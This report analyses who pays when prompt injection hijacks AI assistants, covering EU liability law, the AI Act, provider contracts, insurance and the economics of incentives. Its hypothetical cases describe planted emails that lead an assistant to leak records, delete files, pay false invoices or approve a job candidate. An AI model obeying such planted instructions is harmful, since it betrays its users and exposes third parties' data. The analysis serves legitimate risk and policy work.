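A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after release. A hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. A warning alone cannot make a defective product safe, whereas under the API contracts a well-worded warning helps the provider considerably.

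The parties would dispute whether vulnerability to prompt injection is a defect. The provider would argue that people cannot be entitled to expect resistance that no model has. The claimant would answer that the model should be compared with a safe product, and that if nobody can make a model that safely reads email from strangers and acts on it unsupervised, nobody should sell one for that purpose. The claimant's argument seems stronger against the integrator, which chose the purpose. A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product, and the provider would use it to blame the assistant's permissions.

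Most losses from the hypothetical attack fall outside the directive. It compensates only individuals, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself or to property used exclusively for work. Invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not qualify on their own.

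The integrator's $400,000 is therefore excluded, as are its lost customers and any money that a hijacked agent sends to a thief. The leak copies data without destroying it, so the 20,000 people would have no claim unless, for example, someone developed a recognised psychiatric illness because their medical records were exposed. An attack would qualify if it made a household assistant delete family photographs, or if it made someone ill by turning off the heating in winter.

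People affected by a data leak in the EU can claim compensation under its data protection law, the GDPR, for distress as well as financial loss. In 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear of future misuse can count as damage. It also held that a successful attack does not prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation in charge of the data must show that its measures were appropriate. A company that only processes data for others, as a model provider usually does, is liable if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or ignored their instructions.

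Under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. An integrator that has paid as the manufacturer can seek a contribution under national law from others responsible. The directive expressly allows a small software company to have a manufacturer that uses its software waive that right by contract. A large provider could not use that provision, and an integrator might argue that the exception implies a ban on such waivers for everyone else. But the directive does not state such a ban, so the contract's ordinary liability cap might still apply between the provider and the integrator.

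Suppose a planted email makes a household edition of the assistant delete the private files of 1,000 people, who win $300 each, and a court attributes half of the damage to the model. If the integrator pays the $300,000 and claims half of it back from the provider, a $120,000 cap on the provider's liability could leave the integrator $30,000 short. If the claimants sue the provider instead, an uncapped customer indemnity like OpenAI's might let the provider recover the whole $300,000 from the integrator. The contract may therefore still determine which company bears the loss, even though the directive determines whom the injured people can sue.

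### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Two other EU laws require companies to secure AI products, and the penalties are mostly fines. Neither law gives victims of an injection attack a general right to compensation, though a violation can help a claimant show that a product was defective. Most of the relevant duties are not yet in force.

| Duty | Applies from | Does it reach a hosted model API? |
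|---|---|---|
| AI Act: documentation and, for the most capable models, cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| AI Act: cybersecurity of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Indirectly, through the integrator's system |
| AI Act: written agreement between a high-risk system's maker and its suppliers | Same dates | Yes, if the model is part of such a system |
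| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities | 11 September 2026 | Usually not |
| Cyber Resilience Act: secure design and repair of vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027 | Usually not |

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The Omnibus did not amend the Cyber Resilience Act.

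High-risk systems include those used in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring. An ordinary email assistant would not normally qualify, but the recruiter's CV-screening tool in the NCSC's example would. Article 15, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, will require the tool's maker to guard against attacks that include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A hidden line telling the model to approve a candidate is a fair example. The article requires an "appropriate" level of security, so a successful attack would not automatically put the maker in breach.

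That duty falls on the integrator, which the Act confusingly calls the "provider" of the finished system. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for a hiring tool built on another company's model. They concluded that the tool's maker could be unable to gather the evidence it needs because of gaps in what the model's supplier discloses. The integrator would then be responsible for a component it could not properly examine.

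The amended Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, as set out in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of an "AI model" used in it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance that the maker needs to comply. That could entitle an integrator to injection test results that the standard terms do not promise, but it does not require the supplier to accept any share of a loss. The EU's AI Office may also publish template contract terms for suppliers, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but companies will not have to use them.

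When someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, a separate rule requires the original maker to tell the new maker about "known limitations and failure modes", which would surely include prompt injection. The original maker can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may adapt its system for high-risk use, so a sentence in the terms of service might be enough. The European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines are stricter about whether a general-purpose system is itself high-risk. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a disclaimer will not keep such a system out of the high-risk category if the company's other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

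Companies that use high-risk systems will have duties too. They must monitor the system, report serious incidents to its maker, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Those logs could help settle disputes in which an integrator and a provider blame each other for an attack.

The EU AI Act's duties already in force apply to providers directly. Companies that sell general-purpose models must document them, including for the integrators that build on them. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model "and the physical infrastructure of the model" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). This sounds like a duty to protect the model and its servers from theft, as OpenAI's Security Measures do. The Act's preamble also mentions the circumvention of safety measures, so a regulator could read the duty more broadly. *Robustness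 and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in both Article 55 and Article 15.

A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet these duties. It requires them to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Prompt injection is not on the list, though it can contribute to some of these risks. The leak of one company's mail is also much smaller than the large-scale harms that the code mainly covers.

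The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and standalone software with network connectivity, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix new ones promptly. Read strictly, that requirement would be hard to meet for any product containing a language model, because prompt injection is a well-known vulnerability that nobody can remove. A manufacturer would presumably argue that it had made the vulnerability unexploitable in its own product by restricting what the model can do.

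Whether the act applies depends on how the company delivers its product. A service that customers reach only through a website or API is generally outside it. Remote processing counts as part of a product only if the product needs it to work and the manufacturer designed the processing or had it designed under the manufacturer's responsibility. If a provider sells a desktop assistant that runs on its own hosted model, the model is probably covered. If an integrator sells a similar program that calls another company's API, the program is covered but the model probably is not, and the integrator has to manage the model's risks. An integrator that offers the same assistant only in a web browser may fall outside the act.

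Covered manufacturers must already warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A covered integrator would therefore have to report such an attack to the authorities, even if it hesitated to tell its provider for fear of suspension.

Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The maker of a downloadable CV-screening tool could therefore satisfy both acts with one set of security work, while a competitor that sells the same tool only as a web service would have to satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act directly.

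## What contract surveys, negotiated deals and insurance policies show

Courts will probably enforce most of these clauses between businesses, so an integrator that wants more protection has to negotiate for it or buy insurance. Surveys suggest that the major providers' terms are fairly typical of the industry. Large buyers can negotiate better terms. California State University, for example, got OpenAI to promise to repay the cost of investigating a data leak. The integrator with the email assistant spends $120,000 a year and has much less bargaining power. If its insurance policy has no AI exclusion, its insurer is likely to pay far more of the $2 million loss than its provider will.

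### Surveys of published terms

Coding agents read files and run commands, so they are an obvious target for prompt injection. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 documents covering nine AI coding tools, as they stood on 12 February 2026. Two researchers independently read the documents and classified clauses on ownership, responsibility and liability, data use, and delegated action. The providers consistently gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for checking it. Their terms on lawsuits differed more. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains all required users to indemnify them, but some of these clauses were broader than others.

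Treude argues that these terms treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, so delegating a task counts as using a tool. That reasoning applies poorly to a hijacked agent, which follows an attacker's instructions.

However, the sample mixes different kinds of documents. For Anthropic, it includes the consumer terms, which do not govern the API and which limit liability to the greater of $100 or the amount paid. For AWS, it includes only a 2023 service level agreement. The study is good evidence of a common pattern but cannot show how often API contracts contain a particular clause.

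Consumer terms follow the same pattern. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 documents from six chatbot services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using 59 questions. Two people answered the questions for each service, then worked with an experienced reader of legal terms to resolve the 86 cases where their answers differed. None of the six companies promised any level of quality, even to paying users, and all made users responsible for outputs.

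Pandit and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 13 providers by Edwards and colleagues, which found that providers assigned the risk of privacy breaches unconditionally to users. Edwards and colleagues asked whether competition would produce fairer terms or whether a "de facto cartel" would keep imposing clauses that suit a few powerful companies. The copyright indemnities show that competition can improve terms for business customers, at least when the improvement costs providers little.

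### The TermScout figures

Articles about AI contracts often report that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability and only 33% indemnify customers against intellectual property claims. Both figures come from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. They seem to have first appeared in Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published on Stanford Law School's website in March 2025. The article compares AI vendors with sellers of software as a service (SaaS), which customers use online.

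| Contract term | AI vendors | SaaS vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Indemnifies the customer against intellectual property claims | 33% | Not given |

The 88% figure is only seven percentage points above the 81% for ordinary software. It also measures only whether a cap exists, so a cap of ten years' fees would count the same as a cap of one month's. The difference in documentation warranties is much larger. Anthropic, like most AI vendors in the sample, does not give that warranty, while OpenAI does.

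Mack does not give the number of AI contracts or name the vendors. Every percentage for AI vendors in the article would fit a sample of 24 contracts (21 of 24 is 88%, and 8 of 24 is 33%). The real sample may be much larger, but in a sample of 24, the seven-point difference in liability caps would amount to fewer than two contracts.

The 33% figure also seems to conflict with the intellectual property indemnities that all five major providers offer. This is probably because the survey counts each vendor once, regardless of size, and includes companies that sell AI products as well as those that train models. Many integrators would therefore count as AI vendors.

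None of these figures measures protection against prompt injection. TermScout leaves AI-specific security clauses out of its ratings because the market has no agreed benchmark for them yet, according to its *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist*.

### How signed contracts differ from published forms

A vendor's published contract form is only its opening offer. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) used TermScout data to compare 880 vendors' forms with 289 negotiated agreements, all for low-risk technology purchases under US law. About 97% of the forms and 93% of the negotiated agreements capped the vendor's liability. Customers rarely removed the cap, but they often loosened it.

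They did so mainly with a super-cap, a second and usually higher limit for certain claims, such as those over a data breach. Super-caps appeared in 6% of vendors' forms and 32% of negotiated agreements. Exceptions to the cap appeared in 43% of the forms and more than 75% of the agreements. The forms and agreements may have come from different companies, so the differences don't directly measure what negotiation achieved. But they are large enough to show that someone who reads only published forms will underestimate what some customers get.

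More recent data suggest that super-caps are much rarer in ordinary SaaS deals. Common Paper, which supplies free standard contracts and software for signing them, based its *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) on 16,140 signed agreements, including confidentiality agreements. In the year to June 2026, 6.9% of the cloud service agreements had a super-cap for at least one kind of claim, and 3.8% had one for privacy and security breaches. The general cap equaled the fees in 96% of the cloud service agreements.

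The two sources probably differ because Common Paper counts every signed service agreement, including those that nobody negotiated. Its data are more relevant to contracts between integrators and their end customers, since many integrators sell SaaS. The data also suggest that customers care more about preventing AI training on their data than about raising liability caps for security breaches. In 2026, 14% of service agreements prohibited the vendor from training AI on the customer's data, nearly four times the share with a super-cap for security breaches. But many vendors give up little by accepting a training ban, so the difference partly reflects what vendors will concede.

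### What California State University negotiated

On 17 January 2025, OpenAI signed an eighteen-month, $16.92 million contract with California State University. Most of the money paid for 500,000 ChatGPT accounts, but the terms also allowed the university to build products on the API. The news organisation CalMatters later published the contract, including an order form marked "Confidential & Proprietary".

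The university's contract requires OpenAI to report a "Security Incident" within 72 hours and reimburse the university "in full" for the costs of investigating and remedying it. Those costs include notices to the people affected, a year of credit monitoring if the data could help identity thieves, legal fees and regulators' fines. OpenAI must also carry at least $10 million of cyber insurance.

The contract does not mention prompt injection, but its definition of a Security Incident might cover it. The definition includes "any use or disclosure of University Data not authorized by this Contract", without requiring a break-in. If a planted email made a ChatGPT agent send student records to a stranger, the university could argue that nobody had authorised the disclosure. A separate clause requires OpenAI to protect the data against "any anticipated threats", and OpenAI could hardly claim that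 it had not anticipated prompt injection.

OpenAI could respond to a claim by citing the clauses on Input, design decisions and third-party content that also appear in its standard terms. This contract is stricter than those terms about beta services, for which it disclaims all liability. A university that connected a preview agent to its mail could therefore recover nothing, even with excellent reimbursement terms.

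The promise to reimburse the university "in full" may also be limited, because a liability cap of twelve months' fees applies to the whole agreement. The cap has an exception for breaches of the confidentiality section but none for breaches of the security section, which contains the reimbursement promise. The university could argue that the specific promise overrides the general cap. Otherwise, it would have to show that the leak also breached the confidentiality section.

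That exception for confidentiality seems to be a concession. A worksheet by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Evaluating ChatGPT Enterprise for "Learn-a-Lot!"* (2024), quotes OpenAI's standard business terms from two months earlier, which had no such exception. But the university's contract used a different OpenAI template, so the exception may have been available to other large customers.

A large customer's ordinary cap can be generous and still fall well short of the loss from a large leak. Once the university had paid $15 million for its second term, its cap would have been at least that high. The email assistant's loss came to $100 for each person affected. At that rate, a leak involving all 500,000 account holders would cost $50 million, more than three times the $15 million paid.

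The university also has the right to see OpenAI's security assessments and, where the law requires it, to send in an outside auditor at its own expense. If an audit found a material departure from the contract's requirements, OpenAI would be in breach even without a leak. This could be more useful than reimbursement, because it lets the university complain about weak security before it suffers a loss. But an audit of encryption and passwords would not show how often the model follows planted instructions.

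### What federal agencies get

The US government has obtained different concessions. Anthropic's terms for sales to federal agencies through the reseller Carahsoft include two warranties that its standard terms lack. Anthropic warrants that its services "have been developed and are intended to operate" in accordance with their model cards, which describe each model and its test results. It also warrants that the services' overall security will not materially decrease during the order.

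Both warranties could help an agency after an injection attack. If Anthropic replaced a model with one that followed planted instructions twice as often, the agency could argue that overall security had decreased. Anthropic might reply that better protection elsewhere had made up for it. The model card warranty is weaker, since a model can be "intended" to resist attacks and still fail. The agency would also face the usual liability cap, based here on the fees the reseller paid Anthropic for the agency's use over the previous twelve months.

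Google warrants to public-sector customers who buy through its partners that its services will perform substantially as their written materials describe, but only for 60 days. Its liability is unlimited for some claims, including fraud and personal injury, but not for data breaches. Even very large public customers therefore do not automatically get a super-cap (a separate, higher liability limit) for security.

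### What confidential deals may contain

These examples come mostly from public bodies because they often have to disclose their contracts. A bank or a large software company that spends $50 million a year on a provider's models may have better terms, including a security indemnity, and nobody outside the deal would know. Or it may have accepted worse terms than Cal State's in exchange for a discount. Published contracts rarely show what a customer gave up to get a clause.

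Laws can also limit what public bodies may promise a supplier, so a provider may concede a point to a public university that it would refuse a private company. And a published contract may not be final. Cal State and OpenAI agreed to spend 60 days after signing discussing any further terms the university needed.

The absence of a published indemnity for prompt injection is therefore weak evidence that none exists. It is better evidence that smaller integrators that accept standard terms don't have one, since they get the terms the provider publishes.

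### What OpenAI demands from its own suppliers

OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) sets out what OpenAI asks of its own suppliers. The table below compares those demands with what OpenAI promised Cal State.

| Subject | OpenAI's promises to Cal State | OpenAI's demands on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 48 hours |
| Cost of responding to a leak | All investigation and remediation costs, possibly subject to the cap | Certain legally required or agreed costs if the supplier broke the security rules, subject to the cap |
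| Penetration tests | At least yearly, with summaries on request | Yearly, by an outside firm, with summaries |
| Serious vulnerabilities | Repair as soon as possible, depending on the risk | Repair within 60 days, or an explanation of the remaining risk |
| Inspection | Where the law requires it, at the university's expense | On reasonable notice, until a year after the contract ends |

As a buyer, OpenAI mostly asks suppliers for information and inspection rights. It does not require them to accept unlimited liability for a breach, and any cap in the supplier's contract also limits OpenAI's claim for response costs. These terms make the cap in its customer contracts look less like a privilege for AI companies. OpenAI's demands on suppliers are its opening position, though, and a large cloud company might refuse some of them.

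The 60-day rule is the most useful one for prompt injection. A supplier that cannot fix a critical or high-severity vulnerability affecting OpenAI's data within 60 days must promptly tell OpenAI about its "compensating controls and residual risk". Although no provider could fix prompt injection in that time, any of them could tell integrators which defences it runs and how often attacks still succeed. An integrator could propose the same clause to OpenAI, which would have difficulty calling it unworkable because it requires the clause of its own suppliers.

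### The gap between two contracts

An integrator has to cover the difference itself if it promises its end customers more than its provider has promised it.

Suppose one end customer pays the integrator $200,000 a year and negotiates a super-cap of five times its annual fees for data breaches. A successful injection attack could leave the integrator owing that customer $1 million. The provider's liability is capped at $120,000, so at least $880,000 of that would be unrecoverable from the provider. The next table varies the example, assuming that each end customer's loss reaches its super-cap.

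| Situation | Integrator owes | Provider pays at most | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One end customer; provider broke a promise | $1 million | $120,000 | $880,000 |
| One end customer; provider broke no promise | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Three end customers; provider broke a promise | $3 million | $120,000 | $2.88 million |
| One end customer; provider broke a promise and had agreed to a super-cap of five times fees | $1 million | $600,000 | $400,000 |

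The third row is the most dangerous. Each end customer negotiates its own super-cap, but a single cap limits everything the provider owes the integrator under their contract. An attack that works on one customer's mailbox may well work on the others, so the integrator's debts can multiply while the most it can recover from the provider stays the same.

Lawyers have described similar problems with ordinary AI errors. Mondaq's *10 critical clauses for AI vendor contracts* describes a service company that delivered AI-generated work containing an unsupported claim about regulatory compliance. Its client faced penalties, and the service company had to pay because the AI vendor's contract limited the vendor's liability. The account names nobody, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

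Integrators can respond by promising their customers less. Common Paper found that 20% of service agreements in 2026 contained a negotiated edit about AI, up from less than 4% two years earlier. Some of the new clauses make the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of outputs, on the ground that the customer controls how the AI behaves. These clauses mostly concern wrong answers. An end customer would have good reason to resist a clause that made it responsible for a hijacked assistant. If it accepted, the loss would shift from the integrator to the customer, one step further from the company that trained the model.

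An integrator could instead ask its provider for a matching super-cap. If the integrator pays $120,000 a year, the provider would be risking more than eight years of those fees. A provider might agree for a higher price, but insurers more commonly sell that kind of protection.

### How existing policies treat an injection loss

Companies usually buy separate insurance policies for different risks, and some of them don't clearly cover an injection attack. Wordings vary, so the integrator would have to read its own policies to find out whether it is covered.

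Cyber insurance is the closest match. A typical policy pays for investigators, lawyers and notification letters after a data breach, and covers claims by the people affected. It could therefore cover both the integrator's $400,000 in response costs and the $1.6 million in claims. The main uncertainty is what triggers the cover. Some policies require unauthorised access to a computer system, and an insurer could argue that the attacker only sent an email and never entered a system. Others cover any wrongful disclosure of personal information, and an injection attack fits that wording much better.

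Stolen money is harder to insure. If the assistant had paid a false invoice, the insurer might treat the loss as social engineering, which means tricking someone into making a payment. Cyber policies often cover such losses only up to a lower limit, such as $250,000. Crime policies may cover computer fraud up to a higher limit, but courts have disagreed about when that cover applies to deceptive emails.

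In *Medidata Solutions v. Federal Insurance* (2018), a federal appeals court in New York held that computer fraud insurance covered the loss when employees wired nearly $4.8 million to thieves whose emails appeared to come from an executive. Two years earlier, another appeals court had ruled for the insurer in *Apache v. Great American*, partly because the fraudulent email was only one step towards a payment that employees authorised. A company whose AI agent was hijacked by an email could argue that its case is stronger than either, because the email directly manipulated the software that made the payment. The insurer would answer that the company had authorised the agent to pay invoices.

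Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), covers claims that a company's work or product failed a customer. Technology companies often buy it together with cyber cover in one policy. An end customer's lawsuit over the assistant fits that description of E&O claims, but many E&O policies exclude liability that exists only because the company agreed to it in a contract. An integrator that promised to indemnify its provider or an end customer regardless of fault might therefore have no cover for that promise.

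General liability insurance mainly covers physical injury and property damage. Standard US forms do not count electronic data as tangible property, and since 2014 insurers have had a standard exclusion for the disclosure of personal information. Such insurance would probably not have covered the email assistant's leak even before insurers began writing exclusions for AI. It could apply if a planted instruction caused a building's heating system to injure someone.

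Even good insurance can run out if several customers make claims in the same year. If the integrator's policy pays at most $1 million a year, it could cover one end customer's $1 million claim, minus the deductible, but three such claims would leave at least $2 million unpaid.

The insurer also has little chance of making the provider pay. An insurer that has paid a claim can usually pursue whoever caused the loss, but it has only the rights its customer had. If the liability cap limits the integrator to recovering $120,000 from the provider, the insurer can't recover more than that either.

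### AI exclusions

According to TermScout's *The 2026 Contract Trust Report* (2026), insurance "stopped being a reliable backstop" for AI risk in 2025. TermScout sells contract analysis, so it has a reason to stress the limits of insurance, but insurers did start preparing exclusions that year.

Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. One removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Another removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and a third applies to liability for products and completed work. Insurers can choose whether to use the exclusions, so a company has to check at renewal whether its insurer has added one.

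These exclusions matter less for a data leak than they seem to, because general liability insurance already covered little of the loss. A broader exclusion drafted by the insurer W. R. Berkley could matter much more. Berkley called it "absolute", and it applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. It was written for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. An integrator whose only product is an AI assistant would have almost no professional liability cover left under that wording.

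A broad exclusion can also lead to disputes over what caused a loss. If an attacker steals an employee's password and then uses the company's AI assistant to search for valuable files, the insurer could say the loss involved AI, while the company would call it an ordinary break-in.

### Policies written for AI

Some insurers have instead explicitly promised to cover AI losses. In 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition added wording to confirm that a security failure or data breach includes one caused by AI. That helps with an injection attack, though the integrator would still have to show that the event was a security failure and not just a bad answer. In March 2025, Google Cloud announced that Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re would offer its customers cyber insurance with explicit AI cover. This lets customers insure some of the risk that Google's contract leaves with them, but the insurers, not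 Google, would pay the claims.

Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025 that pays when an AI product performs worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, the policy could cover the resulting losses. Measuring accuracy this way is better suited to gradual decline than to prompt injection. An assistant could process a million emails correctly but leak 20,000 people's data by following one planted instruction, and its accuracy would barely change.

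The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, links insurance to a security standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. The standard requires companies to test their agents against adversarial inputs, including prompt injection, and to repeat technical tests at least every three months. Frequent testing makes sense because a new model, tool or attack can quickly make old results useless.

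A company that insures the products it certifies loses money when they fail, so it has a reason to be strict that an ordinary certification firm lacks. That incentive is weaker if other insurers carry most of the risk, as they usually do when a start-up arranges the cover. A standard-setter also has a reason to be lenient, because it earns more when more companies pass.

### Whether cyber insurance has improved security

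Insurers improved fire safety partly by inspecting buildings and charging lower premiums for those with sprinklers. People have hoped for decades that insurers would do the same for computer security, but the results so far are modest. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, a 2021 paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, concluded that insurance had done less to improve security practices than policymakers hoped. Insurers were competing for customers in a growing market, which gave them little reason to turn away companies with poor security.

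After heavy losses from ransomware, insurers raised prices around 2020 and 2021 and began to insist on controls such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many companies adopted these controls to get or keep their cover. It is hard to know how many would have done so anyway, since fear of ransomware alone could have persuaded them.

Some of these controls work better than others. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for instance by removing unnecessary features and accounts, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that didn't. Multi-factor authentication had a much smaller effect unless companies used it everywhere that mattered. These are correlations, and companies that harden their systems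 probably do other things well too, but they show that insurers can learn from claims which safeguards deserve a discount.

A company that gives false answers on an insurer's security questionnaire can lose its coverage. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An integrator could also lose its policy if it told its insurer that a person approves every outgoing file and then let customers turn approvals off.

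Insurers have much less experience with prompt injection than with ransomware, so they cannot yet be confident which safeguards reduce claims. They also deal mainly with the integrator, and can set conditions on its permissions, approvals and tests but not on the model's training. An insurer could still influence providers by charging integrators less for products built on models that resist attacks better. To set that discount, it would need claims records that identify the model and show whether the model's failure or the integrator's permissions caused most of the loss.

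## What economic theory predicts about who will fix the flaw

Economic theory predicts that integrators, which bear nearly all of the loss, will buy the safeguards that save them more than they cost. Whether providers make their models more resistant depends mainly on whether integrators can tell a resistant model from a weak one. If they can, the liability clauses matter little. Otherwise, a provider that bears none of the loss may refuse to spend $10 million even when that would save its customers $30 million.

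### The least-cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi took it as given that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do that is to make the least-cost avoider pay for a loss, meaning the party that can prevent it most cheaply. According to Pardolesi and Tassone in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he also cared about the hardship of a large loss that falls on somebody who cannot spread it, and about the expense of running the legal system. A provider with thousands of customers can spread a loss better than a small integrator can, which counts in favour of provider liability even where the integrator could prevent the loss more cheaply.

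The test works best for accidents that either party could prevent alone, as Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain in a survey of liability rules. It suits prompt injection less well because both the provider and the integrator need to take precautions. The answer also varies between products. Removing an assistant's ability to send mail has almost no effect if it only summarises documents, but would ruin an email assistant.

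The cheaper avoider may also change over time. A new training method could make it the provider next year, and a better permission system could later make it the integrator again. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of work by Professor Rizzo, argues that technological change makes the cheaper avoider too hard for courts to identify. Rizzo concluded that courts should stop trying and apply strict liability, which is at least predictable.

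Richard Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, criticised Calabresi for condemning negligence law without studying how it worked in practice. The same criticism applies to anyone who names a least-cost avoider for prompt injection without measuring what the defences achieve.

### Bargaining around a liability clause

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain easily, they will agree on the efficient precautions regardless of whom the law makes liable. Suppose a provider could spend $5,000 to fix a flaw that would otherwise cause an integrator $15,000 in losses. If the provider were liable for those losses, it would spend the $5,000 to avoid them. If the integrator had to bear them, it could offer the provider $10,000 to fix the flaw, and both would gain. The provider would fix the flaw either way, and the liability rule would only determine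 who pays for it.

Integrators on standard terms can't easily strike that bargain. An improvement to a shared model protects every customer, so each integrator would rather the others paid for it. Organising thousands of them to pay together would also be expensive.

Competition can sometimes produce the same result without negotiation. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses the example of food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they will add the expected cost of illness to the price of the meal, and a dirty restaurant will lose business even if nobody can sue it. But if diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen cannot charge more for doing so. Every restaurant then stays dirty, even though diners are right about the average risk.

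### An invented market of 2,000 integrators

Suppose 2,000 integrators build on one provider's model. Each pays $120,000 a year and has a one-in-40 chance each year of suffering the email assistant's $2 million loss, so each expects to lose $50,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $15,000 a year, such as software that restricts where the assistant can send files, halves the chance of an attack succeeding. It cuts each integrator's expected loss by $25,000 a year, so they all buy it.

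The provider could then spend $10 million a year making the model more resistant, which would cut each integrator's remaining expected loss from $25,000 to $10,000 and save the 2,000 integrators $30 million in total. Without the safeguards, the same fix would leave each integrator with an expected loss of $30,000.

| Precautions taken | Cost of safeguards | Cost of provider's fix | Expected losses | Total |
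|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Safeguards only | $30 million | $0 | $50 million | $80 million |
| Provider's fix only | $0 | $10 million | $60 million | $70 million |
| Both | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million | $60 million |

The total cost is lowest when both sides act, but a provider that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to spend $10 million on the fix unless it can recover the money. It breaks even if it can charge each integrator $5,000 more, a price rise of about 4%. The integrators should be willing to pay this, since the fix is worth $15,000 to each of them. The provider could also gain by keeping customers who would otherwise switch to a competitor. If it earns $50,000 a year from each integrator, keeping 200 of them for a year would cover the cost of the fix.

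The usual liability cap would add little to these incentives. Suppose the provider had to pay the full $120,000 after every successful attack, which is far more than the standard terms require. The fix would reduce each integrator's yearly chance of an attack from one in 80 to one in 200 and save the provider $1.8 million in payments, less than a fifth of what the fix costs. For liability alone to make the fix worthwhile, the cap would have to be about $667,000, or five and a half years' fees.

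Nikita Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a similar market mathematically. One provider chooses how much safety training to give its model, negotiates a fee with each of several competing firms, and then leaves them to add safety training of their own. Accidents add to a firm's costs, which are

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

for each unit it sells. Here *n* is the provider's safety data and *k* is the firm's. The exponent ρ is less than one because general data helps less with a particular firm's task, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The term *a* includes the costs that remain however much training anyone does.

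In this economic model, the provider never pays for an accident, but it can charge integrators more for a safer AI model because that model is worth more to them. It may still invest too little in safety, because its bargaining power gets it only part of their gain. In the invented market, the provider needs a third of the integrators' $30 million gain to cover its costs. If it could get only a quarter, it would leave the AI model unchanged, even though a safer one could have made everyone better off.

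Most APIs charge by the token, but Tsoy finds that providers invest more in safety when they charge a subscription. A price per token discourages firms from using the model, which reduces the gain from making it safer.

Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from the firms to the provider would change the fees but not the amount of safety. This is Coase's conclusion applied to a market for AI models, and it depends on similar conditions. The firms have to know how safe the model is. When the provider is liable, it and each firm also have to agree on how much the firm will invest in safety. Tsoy also assumes that a firm's training can replace the provider's, but restricting an assistant's permissions is a different kind of protection from making its model harder to fool. Finally, the analysis covers errors that decline predictably with more data, while an attacker can look for whatever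 the training missed.

### When buyers cannot measure robustness

The economist George Akerlof described how bad products can drive good ones out of a market when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) illustrates this with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only lemons remain and the price falls to $1,000.

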